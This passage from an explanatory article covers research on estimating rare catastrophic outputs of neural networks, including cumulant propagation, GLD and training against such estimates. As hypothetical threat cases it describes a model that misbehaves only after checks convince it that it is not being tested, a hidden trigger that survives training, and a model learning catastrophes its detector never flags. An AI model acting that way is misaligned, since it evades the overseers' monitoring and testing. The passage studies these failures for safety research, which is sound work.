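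Allowing only distributions that some set of inputs could produce would fix this problem but cause another. Suppose a function on $N$ possible inputs is equally likely to return 1 on exactly one of them or on none, and no feasible computation can tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is $1/(2N)$. A distribution restricted to real inputs can give a nonzero estimate only if it includes the special input, which can't feasibly be found, so the estimate will be zero. Xu concludes that an estimate should probably rest on properties such as moments (averages of powers and products) without requiring that any distribution has them. Cumulant propagation works this way, which is why it can produce the negative probability above.

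Readers of Xu's post also objected that the recipe closely resembles interval propagation, a technique for proving that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer. Interval propagation calculates a guaranteed range for every neuron, and the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. If 256 inputs are each 1 or $-1$ at random and a neuron adds them with weights of $1/16$, the sum has a standard deviation of 1 but a guaranteed range of $-16$ to 16. After another such layer the range is $-256$ to 256. Xu replied that he wants a best guess, not a guarantee, and a best guess doesn't have to widen like this. He conceded that it is then hard to know whether the guess is any good.

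The same critic worried that missed correlations would make the estimates wildly wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves once it is convinced that someone has broken a well-known encryption key, and it runs ten checks to rule out being fooled. If the key is broken in one test scenario in a thousand, and all ten checks pass in exactly those scenarios, the true probability is $10^{-3}$. Treating the checks as independent gives $10^{-30}$. The estimates could also be too high. A model might invent fake weapon instructions for a novel but never give real ones, and an estimator that missed the distinction would indicate a danger that doesn't exist. Xu agreed with the analysis and thought it fairly unlikely that everything would work out as hoped. He aims to track the correlations that training selected and treat the rest as random.

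### Training a network to lower the estimate

During training, developers could also adjust the model's weights to lower the estimated probability of a rare failure. Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training. It therefore provides no training signal if the search finds no input that causes the failure.

GLD's estimate depends on the mean and standard deviation of the logit difference over ordinary inputs, and both change smoothly with the weights. In the "tree" example, the mean was $-12$, the standard deviation 2.4 and the estimate $2.9\times10^{-7}$. Training could lower the estimate to $10^{-9}$ by moving the mean to $-14.4$ or by shrinking the standard deviation to 2, and it wouldn't need any input that produces "tree". Xu proposes an adversarial version for his Gaussian method. It first searches for the Gaussian input distribution with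 the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then trains the model to lower that probability. Because it searches for a region of inputs, it could succeed even when no one can find a specific bad input. Wu and Hilton note that latent adversarial training, an existing technique that perturbs activations instead of inputs, also avoids the search for a bad input.

Researchers have tried training against deductive estimates only on very small networks, and for goals other than preventing rare events. Wu and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimizing an estimate of the average difference between their outputs. This worked, but was slightly less compute-efficient than ordinary training. Wu had more success with small recurrent classifiers (networks that read their input one step at a time). Accuracy measured on samples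 changes only in jumps as the weights change, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. A deductive estimate of accuracy does, and training on it often gave better results than training on the standard loss.

The main objection is that training may exploit the estimator's errors. Suppose the model in the "tree" example also has a hidden trigger that makes it output "tree" on one input in a million. Training lowers GLD's estimate to $10^{-9}$ by changing behaviour on ordinary inputs, but the true probability stays at about $10^{-6}$, so the estimate goes from somewhat too low to a thousand times too low. Optimisation favours such changes whenever they are easier than removing the trigger.

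Wu and colleagues describe a mild version of the problem in their imitation experiment. Ordinary training uses a noisy estimate that is correct on average, so errors in successive steps tend to cancel. The deductive estimate has no noise but is biased, and its errors can push the weights in the same direction at every step. Training also moves the network away from random weights, the only case where anyone has shown the estimate to be accurate.

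The model might also learn to produce catastrophes that the catastrophe detector never flags, and even a perfect estimate of how often the detector returns 1 would miss them. Xu accepted this when a reader raised it, but thought that a detector with even a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, such a detector would return 1 on one input in $10^{12}$, and the estimator would have to distinguish that rate from zero.

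### Long generated reasoning

All of these methods describe a single pass through a network, which produces one token. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and Xu's detector would probably have to do the same to judge a complicated plan. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens computes 80,000 layers, each depending on earlier ones. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the logits on any pass can also change which token is chosen, and with it the rest of the text.

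A reader of the post argued that nothing in it would carry over to this setting. In a single pass, one can at least say which activations would be dangerous, but with long reasoning, a useful detector has to evaluate warning signs and often reject them. It is hard to see how a layer-by-layer calculation could show that the detector is always right.

Xu thought that estimating long reasoning was probably not much harder than estimating a single pass. He expected that an estimator would have to work with the network's abstract concepts even for a single pass, and that long reasoning would require much the same. He also argued that a capable model doesn't get less reliable as its reasoning gets longer, so something must keep its errors from growing, and an estimator that captured this could stay accurate too. Cumulant propagation's error still grows with every layer, even on random networks.
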